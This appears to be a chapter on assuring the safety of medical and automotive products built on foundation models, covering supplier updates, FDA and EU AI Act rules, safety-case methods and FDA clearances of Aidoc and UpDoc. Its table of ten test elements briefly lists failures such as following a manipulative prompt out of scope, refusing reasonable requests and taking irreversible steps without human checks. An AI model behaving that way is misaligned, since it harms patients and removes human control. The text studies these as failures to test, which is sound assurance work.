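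One day the supplier gives notice of a new version. The maker tests it on the 2,000 cases it used before release, for which clinicians had already agreed on the right answers:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, of 2,000 | 1,880 (94%) | 1,920 (96%) |
| Unnecessary alarms, of 1,800 healthy wounds | 110 | 62 |
| Missed infections, of 200 | 10 | 18 |

The new version's average score is two percentage points higher, but it misses almost twice as many infections. The average still rose because nine in ten of the wounds are healthy, and the new version is much less likely to flag those as infected.

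A case-by-case comparison shows that the new version corrects 70 of the old version's errors and makes 30 new ones. The average reflects only the net reduction of 40 errors, which would have been the same with 40 corrections and no new errors. The new version finds four infections that the old one missed, but misses 12 that the old one found. If nine of those 12 patients have dark skin, on which redness is harder to see, the update has made the device worse for a group that has little effect on the average.

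With so few cases, the difference could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good at finding infections, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4 would occur about 8% of the time. The maker therefore can't be sure the new version is worse, but has no grounds for saying it is as safe as the old one.

The maker set a limit of ten missed infections before the test, so it rejects the update. It might reword the prompt and test the update again on fresh cases. If that version passes, the maker can run it alongside the old one for two weeks without showing patients its answers, then release it to 5% of patients.

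The device maker can return to the old version only while the supplier still runs it. After day 90, the maker would have to use a version that failed, start again with another company's model, or withdraw the device. The carmaker is better off because it has its own copy and can refuse an update for as long as it likes. But if it accepts one, it has to repeat the tuning on the 40,000 road scenes and recalibrate any monitor that uses the model's internal numbers.

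### Agreeing on changes in advance

In the US, a maker normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect an authorised device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review some of these changes in advance. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new application if the test results meet the plan's criteria. The first plans date from 2020, several years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

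Innolitics compares such a plan to "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". The comparison fits supplier updates especially well, because the maker can specify only the tests. A company that trains its own narrow network can also specify the change, such as "retrain on 5,000 more scans and leave everything else alone", but the maker of the wound device can write only "adopt the supplier's next version if it passes", without knowing what will be in it. Hall Render sees the same tension between plans for predefined changes and systems whose changes are hard to define beforehand.

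Such a plan can still be useful if its criteria are detailed enough. A separate limit on missed infections would have stopped the bad update, which would have passed a plan that required only 94% accuracy. But a supplier's update comes without a list of changes that the maker could use to work out which other limits the plan needs.

Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, raises two further difficulties. Under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers repeat verification, but these devices may drift even when nobody makes a distinct change. Acceptance criteria should also come from design inputs, the written statements of what a device has to do, but the FDA's paper does not discuss how to write them for generative AI. Lenz suggests that this question should come before the others. That seems right, because a maker that cannot say what the old version had to do can only compare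 the new version's scores with the old one's.

### The FDA's questions and the master file

The FDA published that paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, in August 2026 to gather comments. It is not guidance and changes no policy. One of its 26 questions is about which changes a maker could handle within its own quality system, and another is about changes that the model's supplier initiates. The options range from internal documentation to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). If the FDA required authorisation and it took longer than the supplier's 90 days' notice, the maker of the wound device would have no authorised version left to run.

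The FDA also asks how makers can detect and respond to suppliers' updates, for example through contracts and technical controls. It suggests a voluntary Foundation Model Device Master File to help with what makers cannot see. The supplier would send confidential information directly to the FDA, and a device maker could refer to the file in its own application with the supplier's permission. Hall Render lists possible contents, including the origin of the training data, known limitations and failures, results for subgroups of patients, and commitments about updates. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe.

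The FDA already has a similar system for drugs. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, gives the example of a gel capsule maker that wants to keep its ingredients secret from the drug makers it supplies. But an FDA reviewer can't work out what a model will answer for a particular wound by reading about its architecture and data, the way a chemist can work out a good deal about how a capsule will behave from its ingredients. The device maker, which has to do the hazard analysis, might not even see the file.

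One objection is that suppliers have little reason to take part. In its question about the files, the FDA refers to their "limited incentive to disclose". Medical devices are a tiny part of most suppliers' business, and a file listing known failures could be used against them in a lawsuit. One reply is that confidentiality makes disclosure less risky, and a single file could serve many device makers. Innolitics also expects disclosure to become a selling point, because device makers would prefer a model that is easier to get through review. That seems plausible for a supplier that wants medical customers, but much less so for one whose model device makers will buy anyway.

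Another response is to put more legal responsibility on technology companies. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that groups representing healthcare providers are lobbying the FDA to do this because they believe the makers of these tools are best placed to evaluate them. But a device maker that bought its model may lack the information to evaluate it. Unless a contract or law extends the responsibility to the model's supplier, it falls on the device maker alone. Kayla Cristales, another lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive, expects the FDA to be "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates".

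An integrator can avoid surprise updates by choosing a model whose parameters it can download and keep. But it still won't know what was in the training data unless the developer publishes that too.

### Who owes what under the EU AI Act

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes foundation models, to supply documentation to companies that build on their models and to keep it up to date. The documentation must give those companies a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations and help them meet their own obligations. Makers of high-risk systems have separate duties under the Act. Openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation requirement unless the Act classes them as posing systemic risk.

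The maker of a high-risk system has the heavier duties, including risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as safety components in electricity supply, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices.

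One of the postponed duties requires the maker and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the maker needs to comply. This could help an integrator more than the standard documentation, but the two companies have to negotiate the details, and a small device maker has little bargaining power. Like the FDA's change control plans, the Act also lets a maker avoid a new assessment for changes it determined in advance. However, the provision covers systems that continue to learn after release, and it is not clear that this includes a supplier replacing one fixed version with another.

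Cars mostly fall under vehicle approval law rather than this part of the Act. Suppliers must still give carmakers the standard documentation.

That documentation would not be enough for a hazard analysis. The Act's minimum list includes the model's intended tasks, architecture, input and output formats, and the type and origin of its training data. The analysts listed four explanations for the answer of 70 at the roadworks. The documentation would help with one of them, that software picked the wrong number out of the model's reply, because it gives the output format a programmer needs. To check the two explanations that concern training, the analysts would need to know whether the model had learned from occupied roadworks and how it links workers to speed. A description such as "licensed photographs and public web pages" would tell them where the data came from but would not answer either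 question.

The list doesn't require examples of failures, results for particular conditions, notice before updates or continued access to old versions. For models with systemic risk, the Act requires detailed evaluation results, but these go to regulators on request, not to integrators. The carmaker would get more use from 500 scenes that proved difficult in the supplier's own tests than from a full inventory of the pretraining data. It could run those scenes through its tuned model right away and again after every update.

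## The safety case: arguing that the whole system is safe enough

By now the carmaker has a hazard analysis, test results, some limits and monitors, and a little documentation from its supplier. None of these shows by itself that the car is safe enough to sell. Engineers combine them in a safety case, a structured argument like the one Yu and colleagues built for the SimLingo driving model.

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces safety cases to the British nuclear industry, which adopted them in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. The regulator sets goals, and each operator works out how to meet them and argues that it has done so. Offshore oil, railways and, most recently, high-rise housing adopted the practice after their own disasters. The approach is attractive for foundation models because the regulator doesn't have to know in advance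 what evidence a new technology will need.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A claim is a statement about the system or its surroundings, such as "the car never exceeds 80 km/h". Evidence is a measurement, test result or other observation. The argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, is enough to establish a larger claim. Engineers often draw the claims, evidence and argument as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, with the most general claim at the top. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites evidence from 2014 that three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

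The argument is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published framework for advanced AI in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough.

A defeater is a reason an argument might fail. Suppose the carmaker buys a map of current roadworks, as the hazard analysis suggested, and has the controller cap the speed at 30 km/h wherever the map shows people at work. The speed model then matters only at sites missing from the map. The top claim is that the car passes road workers at more than 30 km/h less than once in 50,000 times. The supporting claims, again with invented numbers, might be these:

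| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The hazard analysis covers the ways the car can be too fast at roadworks | STPA tables and an outside review | Nobody considered crews without signs or cones |
| 2. The map shows at least 98% of occupied roadworks | Surveyors visited 150 sites, and all were on the map | The surveyors got their list from the authority that supplies the map |
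| 3. At sites on the map, the controller keeps the car at or below 30 km/h | Specification, code review and tests | The map places a site 100 metres too far along the road |
| 4. At other sites, the model returns 30 or less in time on at least 99.9% of approaches (**no specification**) | 3,000 recorded approaches without an error | The recordings come from sites on the map |
| 5. Claims 1 to 4 stay true after release | A fixed model version and monthly checks of the map | The authority stops reporting short jobs |

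If the controller works, the car goes too fast only when the map lacks a site and the model also fails there. Multiplying 2% by 0.1% gives one in 50,000. The surveys and the recordings each support their figure with 95% confidence, so the carmaker can be at least 90% confident in both figures.

The defeater in the fourth row invalidates this argument. The carmaker used the map to find roadworks to record, so every recorded site was on the map. The sites missing from the map are mostly emergency repairs, such as a burst water main where the crew has put out two cones and no sign. If the model fails on 5% of those, the true rate is 2% of 5%, or one in 1,000, which is fifty times worse than claimed. The multiplication and all 3,000 results are correct, but the results come only from mapped sites, and the argument needs the failure rate at unmapped ones.

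Bloomfield and Rushby warn about this step when they ask that evidence support a useful claim as well as a measured one. The carmaker has shown that the model passed 3,000 recorded approaches, but it needs to show that the model copes with roadworks that are not on the map. It could record 3,000 approaches to unmapped sites, which would be slow because such sites are rare, or it could weaken the top claim.

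### The step that a specification would support

Engineers support claims 3 and 4 in different ways, although the claims look alike in the table. Bloomfield and Rushby divide the work that follows the hazard analysis into three verification tasks: showing that the specification satisfies the safety requirements ("intent"), that the implementation meets the specification ("correctness"), and that anything in the implementation that nobody required does no unacceptable harm ("innocuity").

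For claim 3, the specification might state that the controller applies a limit of 30 km/h from 100 metres before a mapped site until 20 metres after it. A reviewer can check that 100 metres is enough distance for the car to slow down, check that the code follows the specification, and look for code that does anything else. Tests then add evidence for a conclusion the reviewer already has reasons to believe.

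Claim 4 has a requirement and a trained network, but no specification between them. There is therefore no document against which to judge intent or correctness, and innocuity would have to cover nearly everything the model learned in pretraining. A mathematical proof would not replace the missing specification. SRI International's page *assurance cases* explains that formal verification shows that one formal model is consistent with another, typically that an implementation matches a specification. The 3,000 recordings therefore have to serve as the only evidence for claim 4.

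### AMLAS and the BIG Argument

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) to give machine-learned components a more systematic safety argument than a collection of test results. Its top claim is that the model satisfies the safety requirements allocated to it in a defined environment. Developers support this claim in six stages: they define the model's role in the system, set its safety requirements, justify the data, justify the training, verify the model, and check it once it is installed. At the data stage, for example, they have to argue that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.

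Habli and colleagues illustrate the training stage with a model that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm. On the same 2,160 decisions, clinicians made a large change 3% of the time, while the model recommended one 35% of the time. The researchers gave the model the change in dose as an input, added a penalty for large changes to its training objective, and retrained it, which reduced the model's rate to 8%.

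Here, a clinical hazard can be traced to a line in the training objective, which is usually not possible with a pretrained model. But the 8% rate is still almost three times the clinicians' rate, so someone would have to argue that it is acceptable or that another part of the system catches the bad recommendations. AMLAS provides a structure for that argument but does not determine whether it is sound.

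The carmaker could apply AMLAS to its 40,000 road scenes and its recorded approaches, but it would get stuck at the data stage because it has never seen the pretraining data. AMLAS is for models that developers train and test for a specific purpose. The York group's newer BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) Argument also covers general-purpose models. It has four modules. At the top, an ethics argument covers who benefits, who bears the risk, and how to weigh safety against matters such as privacy and fairness. Below it, a system argument covers the whole vehicle or clinic, both inside and outside its operating conditions. The system argument rests on arguments about individual models, which use AMLAS for purpose-specific models and a separate module for general-purpose ones. When a developer builds a purpose-specific model on top of a general-purpose one, as the carmaker has, an optional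 link connects the two arguments.

For a carmaker, the general-purpose module is the least developed part. Its top claim is that the model's capabilities "do not cause unacceptable outcomes". For each capability, the developer argues either that the model can't cause such an outcome or that controls reduce the risk. Habli and colleagues adapted this approach from *Safety Cases* (2024), which lists sixteen arguments for advanced AI and rates them on practicality, strength and how well they extend to very powerful systems. None gets full marks on all three. The module also concerns a different sort of danger, such as a model that helps somebody build a biological weapon. Even if a supplier proved that its model can't do this, the carmaker still wouldn't know how the model handles half-hidden signs.

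Habli and colleagues call this work upstream safety, because it examines a model apart from any particular use, and they call safety in a particular use downstream. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (2025) describes upstream safety as a tributary of downstream safety that "remains a river in its own right". The carmaker needs evidence that falls between the two, about how the general model treats street scenes. Only the supplier could gather this evidence from the training data, and no upstream argument requires it. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have yet to be independently scrutinised.

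### Building on a closed model

In *What's Your Context*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025) write from the perspective of companies that integrate closed-source models into safety-critical products, for example as clinical conversational assistants or to explain a self-driving car's decisions in real time. They extend the BIG Argument to set out what an integrator should consider both upstream and downstream, because suppliers' development of these models can be too complex for established methods, which assume a bounded context.

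Their later paper implies a demanding standard for such companies. Feakins and colleagues object to safety cases that developers write just before release and base on a failure to find problems. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". They therefore think a safety case should begin with the design and continue until the system is retired. They are criticising companies that train advanced models, which can at least change how they train the next one. The carmaker had no part in pretraining decisions, so for that stage it can offer only the kind of evidence they consider insufficient. It can still meet the standard for everything it designed itself and for its decision to buy a map.

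### The dependability perspective

Bloomfield and Rushby would expect claim 4 to be the weak one. Their paper *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) distinguishes two perspectives. From the trustworthiness perspective, developers can assure an AI component directly by careful training, tuning, testing and internal safeguards. From the dependability perspective, which Bloomfield and Rushby favour, the people who build and assess a critical system need "near-complete understanding" of how it works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. Nobody has this understanding of a large neural network, so the safety claim should depend on the network as little as possible.

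Bloomfield and Rushby start from the limits of testing, where n failure-free hours alone give only an even chance of n more. But if engineers have examined the design and are 95% confident that it contains no faults, they calculate that the same n hours make about 10n more failure-free hours likely. Ten thousand hours of testing can then support the first 100,000 hours of service, when only a few copies are in use, and experience from that period supports the next. Aircraft makers can claim extremely low failure rates because they combine tests with this confidence in the design. A carmaker that cannot explain why its model works has little basis for 95% confidence, and without it, n failure-free test hours again give only an even chance of n more.

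The remedy is to base confidence on the system around the AI rather than on the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a range from systems where AI only perceives the surroundings to systems where it does everything, and they think assurance gets harder as the share of conventional engineering falls. They want engineers to aim for "safe use of AI" instead of "safe AI". This means backing up the AI with a simple emergency system, as in their cardboard-box example, or with several, each for a narrow set of conditions such as motorway driving or city traffic, and a selector to choose among them. They think policy makers should require external monitoring and fail-safe mechanisms in high-risk uses, and regulate the deployed system more than the model.

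They also hold the argument to a high standard, in a method they call Assurance 2.0. The case must be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. Whoever writes the case must search for defeaters, and each step should follow from the ones below it without gaps. The writer must also record any residual doubts and show that they are negligible. The carmaker's case is not indefeasible, because learning where the recordings came from changes the conclusion.

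On a strict dependability view, the safety case can't rely on the speed model. Without claim 4, the carmaker can claim only that the car is too fast at fewer than one site in 50, which is what the map supports. To claim more, it would have to add a conventional safeguard, such as a radio beacon that every road crew switches on before starting work. The beacon would probably protect workers more than another year of training the model, but the carmaker can't make road crews carry one.

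### What each side would accept

Others give statistical evidence more weight. Bloomfield and Rushby single out an assurance case by Dong and colleagues that meets many of their conditions but takes much of its evidence from statistical models of the learned components' reliability. They consider this reasonable from the trustworthiness perspective but less so from their own, which would call for run-time checks. AMLAS also allows test results to support a claim about a model if the developers have justified the requirements and the data.

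Koopman, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the demand for arguments without gaps. A self-driving car operates in an open world that nobody can fully predict, so in his view its safety case can't be deductive. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that it can, if its writers state openly which parts are incompletely understood and either monitor them or accept the risk. This is a good rule for writing safety cases, but it works only for doubts that somebody has had, such as whether the map is complete. Koopman's objection still stands for any situation nobody has thought of, which could be something like road crews working without cones.

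For the speed model, someone who accepts statistical evidence would probably be satisfied with a fair sample of 3,000 approaches to unmapped sites, a justification of the tuning data, and monitoring after release. Bloomfield and Rushby would ask why the next 3,000 sites should resemble these. They accept that statistically valid testing may be enough for uses that need only modest confidence and pose no immediate, frequent hazards to life, though they add that typical AI benchmarks don't count as such testing. They might well reject that argument for the speed model.

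How much this matters depends on the required failure rate. Bloomfield and Rushby call one failure in 1,000 weak assurance, one in a million modest and one in a billion strong, and describe these levels as speculative. Their argument is very persuasive at one in a billion, where testing is impractical. Claim 4 needs only one in 1,000 because the map handles most sites. A fair test is feasible at that rate, so the dispute is mainly about whether future cases will resemble the sample. Bloomfield and Rushby's position also depends on some trust in AI, and they concede that both perspectives are necessary because guards for cars often need machine learning themselves.

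### Sources of doubt and how to track them

Engineers can attach confidence arguments to important claims. In the notation that Habli and colleagues use, a black square on a link in the tree points to a separate argument about how far to trust that link. For claim 1, this argument would cover how the analysts generated their scenarios, who reviewed them and how the list gets updated. This keeps the argument that the car is safe because of the map separate from the reasons for trusting the map.

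Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, analyse why such arguments remain uncertain for autonomous systems. They expect some uncertainty to persist however good the methods become, because the surroundings and the system itself are complex. In the roadworks case, streets contain unregistered crews, and nobody can work out in advance how the network will react to them.

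Burton and colleagues recommend causal models of the system and its environment, which allow more rigorous statements about whether the safety requirements are complete and consistent. Even a small one would have helped the carmaker. It would have arrows from "emergency repair" to both "site missing from the map" and "few cones and no sign", and a third arrow from "few cones and no sign" to "model fails". The diagram would make it clear that the model's failure rate at mapped sites is the wrong number to use. A causal model can include only causes that somebody thinks of, so Burton and colleagues also want developers to carry out assurance iteratively and state openly how strong their claims are.

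One way to do this after release is to track safety performance indicators, which Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. These measurements show whether a smaller claim in the safety case still holds. If data from the carmaker's fleet show that 6% of occupied roadworks are missing from the map, claim 2 is wrong and the risk is at least three times the estimate. The company can find this out before anyone is hurt.

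### Whether a safety case makes weak evidence look strong

The carmaker's table looked convincing until somebody asked where the recordings came from. Critics fear that this is typical and that a numbered structure makes thin evidence look rigorous. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that a safety case can become a bureaucratic exercise that does little for safety, a result safety engineers call "paper safety". The review after Britain's Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger.

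Greenblatt, who works on AI alignment, makes a related objection to safety cases for advanced AI. He thinks they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, and that his criticism applies to documents companies write at the end to confirm a decision. That is a fair description of a good safety case, but it does little to address the worry about what a company will produce when the people who write the argument also want to sell the product.

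The search for defeaters is a better reply, because it makes looking for flaws part of the job. But it too depends on who searches. A company can list the defeaters it knows how to answer and leave out one that it doesn't. An outside reviewer who can request the raw recordings is more likely to find the problem with claim 4 than one who sees only the table.

Whether reviewers find such problems is an empirical question. Habli and colleagues note critics' complaint that safety cases lack robust evidence as a regulatory approach, and write that in practice people adopt them on "face validity", because the idea seems sensible. Researchers could test the objection by planting known flaws, like the one in the recordings, in the material for several systems. They would give half the reviewers complete safety cases and the other half the same evidence without the argument. If the first group approved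 more of the flawed systems, the critics would be right.

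## How medical device regulators assess these models

According to MedTech Dive, the FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, most of which don't use generative AI. It recently cleared two newer kinds of product, one that runs on a foundation model and one that holds conversations with patients, through its existing 510(k) process. This process requires a company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. Neither maker had to show how a model behaves when people can ask it anything.

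### Aidoc: eleven yes-or-no questions

Aidoc, an Israeli company, makes software that checks CT scans for urgent problems and alerts a specialist. The version the FDA (2026) cleared on January 7 covers eleven findings in the chest, abdomen and pelvis, such as appendicitis and spleen injury. Aidoc tuned a foundation model on scans labelled for each finding, then locked it, so its parameters stay fixed in use. The predicate, the earlier device it was compared with, was Aidoc's software for detecting tears in the aorta, which also came from a foundation model.

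Aidoc tested each finding separately on 280 stored scans, about half of them positive. The study used many scans for several findings, so it needed only 1,769 in total. The scans came from six US sites, and three senior radiologists determined the right answers.

The main acceptance criterion, set before the test, was an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.95. This is the probability that the software gives a randomly chosen positive scan a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Aidoc also set a goal of 80% for sensitivity, the share of positive scans that the software flags, and for specificity, the share of negative scans that it leaves alone. All eleven findings passed. The table includes the highest and lowest AUC and sensitivity:

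| Finding | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spleen injury | 1.000 | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| Appendicitis | 0.995 | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Abdominal or pelvic abscess | 0.992 | 95.0% | 95.7% |
| Obstructive kidney stone | 0.986 | 94.0% | 96.9% |
| Small bowel obstruction | 0.974 | 95.5% | 96.0% |

Across all eleven findings, the software missed 46 of 1,584 positives.

The study was possible because Aidoc uses the foundation model as an encoder with a fixed set of outputs. A radiologist can mark each flag right or wrong without examining what else the model learned in pretraining, which Aidoc's public summary doesn't describe. The consequences of a miss are also limited, because radiologists still read every scan and the software never moves one down the queue, though patients without a flag may wait slightly longer while flagged patients go first. That helps explain why a goal of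 80% was acceptable for life-threatening conditions.

The results are a weaker guide to performance in a busy emergency department. If 2% of scans showed appendicitis, 1,000 scans would produce about 20 correct flags for it and 22 false ones. Across all findings, the published rates imply an average of 0.27 false flags on a scan with none of the eleven problems, so perhaps one such scan in four would get at least one. Aidoc reports no figure for the device as a whole. It offers four other settings for each finding, and the strictest would cut the average to about 0.04, but at that setting the software missed about one in eight small bowel obstructions.

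Aidoc also says the test scans were distinct from the training scans "in time or center", so some may have come from hospitals that had supplied training data. This makes the study a weaker check on whether the model relies on peculiarities of those hospitals.

### UpDoc: a conversation around a dosing rule

UpDoc is an app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin. Patients report their blood sugar, meals, doses and symptoms by keypad, chat or voice, and the app tells them how much insulin to take. The FDA (2025) cleared it on December 23. The predicate was d-Nav, an older insulin app in which patients enter their data by keypad.

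A part of the software separate from the conversation calculates the dose, based solely on a treatment plan from the patient's clinician. The clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target range and the rule for adjustments. By default, no adjustment can exceed 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

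Makers of this kind of software can write a specification and trace it to tests in the ordinary way. UpDoc did so, and the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* records that reviewers accepted its requirements, design specifications, risk analysis and test evidence, as well as human factors studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. The summary lists both non-clinical performance and clinical studies as "Not applicable".

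The two FDA documents refer to a "Conversation Service" but do not mention a language model or specify what technology the service uses. Innolitics cites UpDoc as a language-model device that the FDA has cleared, while MedTech Dive reported that no device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Both could be right if a language model runs the conversation and the FDA treated the conversation as a way of entering data. Even if UpDoc does use a language model, its clearance is not evidence that the FDA has validated one. The public documents give no error rate for the voice and chat interface.

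Such an error could harm a patient whose blood sugar is 60 milligrams per decilitre, low enough to need sugar right away. If the software records 160, the dosing rule would work perfectly on the wrong number, and the patient would not be told to eat something sweet. The 20% limit wouldn't help, because the hazard is the missing warning. If someone mentions feeling "a bit wobbly since breakfast", the lock works only if the software records this as a symptom. A screen where the patient confirms each entry would catch many of these mistakes. The change control plan that the FDA cleared with the device requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic but lets UpDoc add languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, each of which would need its own check for these errors.

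### A grid for open-ended devices

A chatbot that advises patients in free text can't rely on a fixed list of findings, and a clinician can't write a rule for every question in advance. The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper covers such devices. It is not guidance, and the FDA leaves open whether it has the legal authority for the approaches in it. Covington expects formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance only years later.

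The paper proposes ranking each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts. At the lowest level it gives information that doesn't direct anyone, such as a heart-risk score. At the next it recommends a specific action, then it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts without supervision. The second axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause.

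Innolitics lists the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Advising someone with chest pain on whether to go to hospital, or someone with diabetes on how to adjust insulin, ranks high even though the device only provides information. A device that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The ranking depends on what the function does, and using a language model doesn't by itself raise it.

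Makers can't lower a function's risk rank by adding "talk to your doctor" to specific advice. The FDA may also rank a function as higher risk if patients use it, because they are less able to notice a wrong answer. It would judge whole conversations, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. It would also count needless trips to the emergency department as harm, so a chatbot that sends everyone there would not be safe by default.

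The grid is a sensible way to decide where evidence matters most, but it doesn't yet determine how much evidence a maker needs. Covington notes that the FDA hasn't linked regions of the grid to levels of testing or to the three existing device classes. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, made a similar complaint in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), filed on October 19. It asked for objective criteria and worked examples from different fields of medicine, because two makers could describe similar devices differently. The Chamber also fears sudden jumps in the evidence required across the grid. If a slightly more directive sentence triggered a much larger study, makers would word their products to stay below the threshold, whatever the risk.

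The Chamber wants the grid to guide risk management and evidence without becoming a new classification system, so existing law would still determine which approval route a device takes.

### Ten things to test

The FDA's starting point is that a generative device may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test. Doctors face an unlimited range of patients too, and examiners don't test them on every one. The agency is therefore considering a "competency-based" assessment, modelled loosely on how doctors qualify. It would begin with benchmarking, which means large numbers of tests without patients. The paper has ten elements, from which the maker and the FDA would choose according to the device's use and risk:

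| Group | Element | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | Reassuring a patient whose symptoms are getting worse |
| Safety | Staying within scope | Giving advice outside its purpose after a manipulative prompt, or refusing a reasonable request |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | Presenting contested or outdated information as certain |
| Clinical proficiency | Clinical knowledge | Overlooking a drug interaction |
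| Clinical proficiency | Gathering information | Settling on a diagnosis before asking an obvious question |
| Clinical proficiency | Numbers and measurements | Getting a weight-based dose wrong |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Giving instructions that the patient can't follow |
| Generalisability | Robustness | Changing the advice when the user rephrases the question |
| Generalisability | Performance in subgroups | Working less well for people with some accents |
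| Agentic conduct | Planning and use of tools | Taking an irreversible step without a human check |

The device maker would test the finished device as patients or clinicians will use it, including its prompt and safeguards. A supplier's high score for the model alone would not be enough. The maker would also have to set its test methods and acceptance criteria in advance. The judges, whether people or language models, would have to be independent of both the maker and the supplier.

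Innolitics reports that the FDA is open to shared benchmarks, which would let reviewers compare devices but would also be easier for developers to prepare for. The FDA warns that models may have trained on a public benchmark's questions, that most models may already score near the top, and that the questions may not represent real patients. A private benchmark with new questions each year would avoid some of these problems, but somebody would have to pay for it.

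The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests a general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information, choosing suitable treatments and recognising when a patient needs urgent care. Most of those tasks are already among the FDA's ten elements, so the two largely agree on what to test. They differ more on what a pass means, and the Chamber has a good point here, because a pass on the communication element would be evidence about the conversations in the test but would not establish that the device communicates well in general.

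### From stored cases to real patients

The FDA acknowledges that benchmarking may not show how a device will perform in a clinic, so it adds clinical confirmation. For the invented wound-photograph device, the five forms of confirmation, in order of increasing rigour and exposure of patients, would look like this:

1. **Retrospective evaluation.** The maker runs the device on stored photographs and messages from past patients.
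2. **Shadow deployment.** The device assesses current patients, but nobody involved in their care sees its answers.
3. **Standardised patients.** Trained actors describe symptoms and respond to the device's questions.
4. **Clinician adjudication.** Clinicians judge the device's answers in real cases.
5. **Prospective study.** Patients use the device, and researchers follow what happens to them, sometimes with a randomised control group.

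A low-risk device might need only the simpler forms.

Many medical questions have no single right answer, so the FDA suggests comparing the device with the consensus of a panel of clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice". Suppose a panel decides that 100 patients need a nurse today. If the median clinician would identify 90 of them and the device identifies 91, the device meets the median-clinician standard but still misses nine patients. Digital Health Insights points out that human clinicians don't face a strict limit on errors either.

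Comparing the total number of missed patients does not show which patients were missed. Different clinicians would probably miss different patients, so a colleague might well notice the infection the next day, but every copy of the device would miss the same kind of patient. The maker would therefore also need results for each patient group, some of which the benchmark's subgroup element should provide.

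### Whether an exam predicts practice

Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* compares benchmarking to board exams and clinical confirmation to supervised practice. *The Relationship Between Licensing Examination Performance and the Outcomes of Care by International Medical School Graduates* (Norcini, Boulet and colleagues, 2014) found that each extra point on a US licensing exam was associated with a 0.2% lower death rate among the doctors' hospital patients. The exam doesn't have to cover everything, because candidates have also spent years talking to patients under supervision.

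In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Some participants could consult one of three language models, while a control group used whatever source they liked. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Some left out important symptoms, and others did not take up the model's correct suggestion. Neither medical benchmarks nor tests with simulated patients predicted these failures.

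Even within an exam, a good score can depend on how the questions are written. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Bedi, Jiang and colleagues took 68 multiple-choice questions and replaced the right answer with "none of the other answers". Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points for the most robust model and 38 for the least. A drop of 38 points suggests that the model had often recognised a familiar answer without working out why it was right, though the study did not test doctors, who might also find the new version harder.

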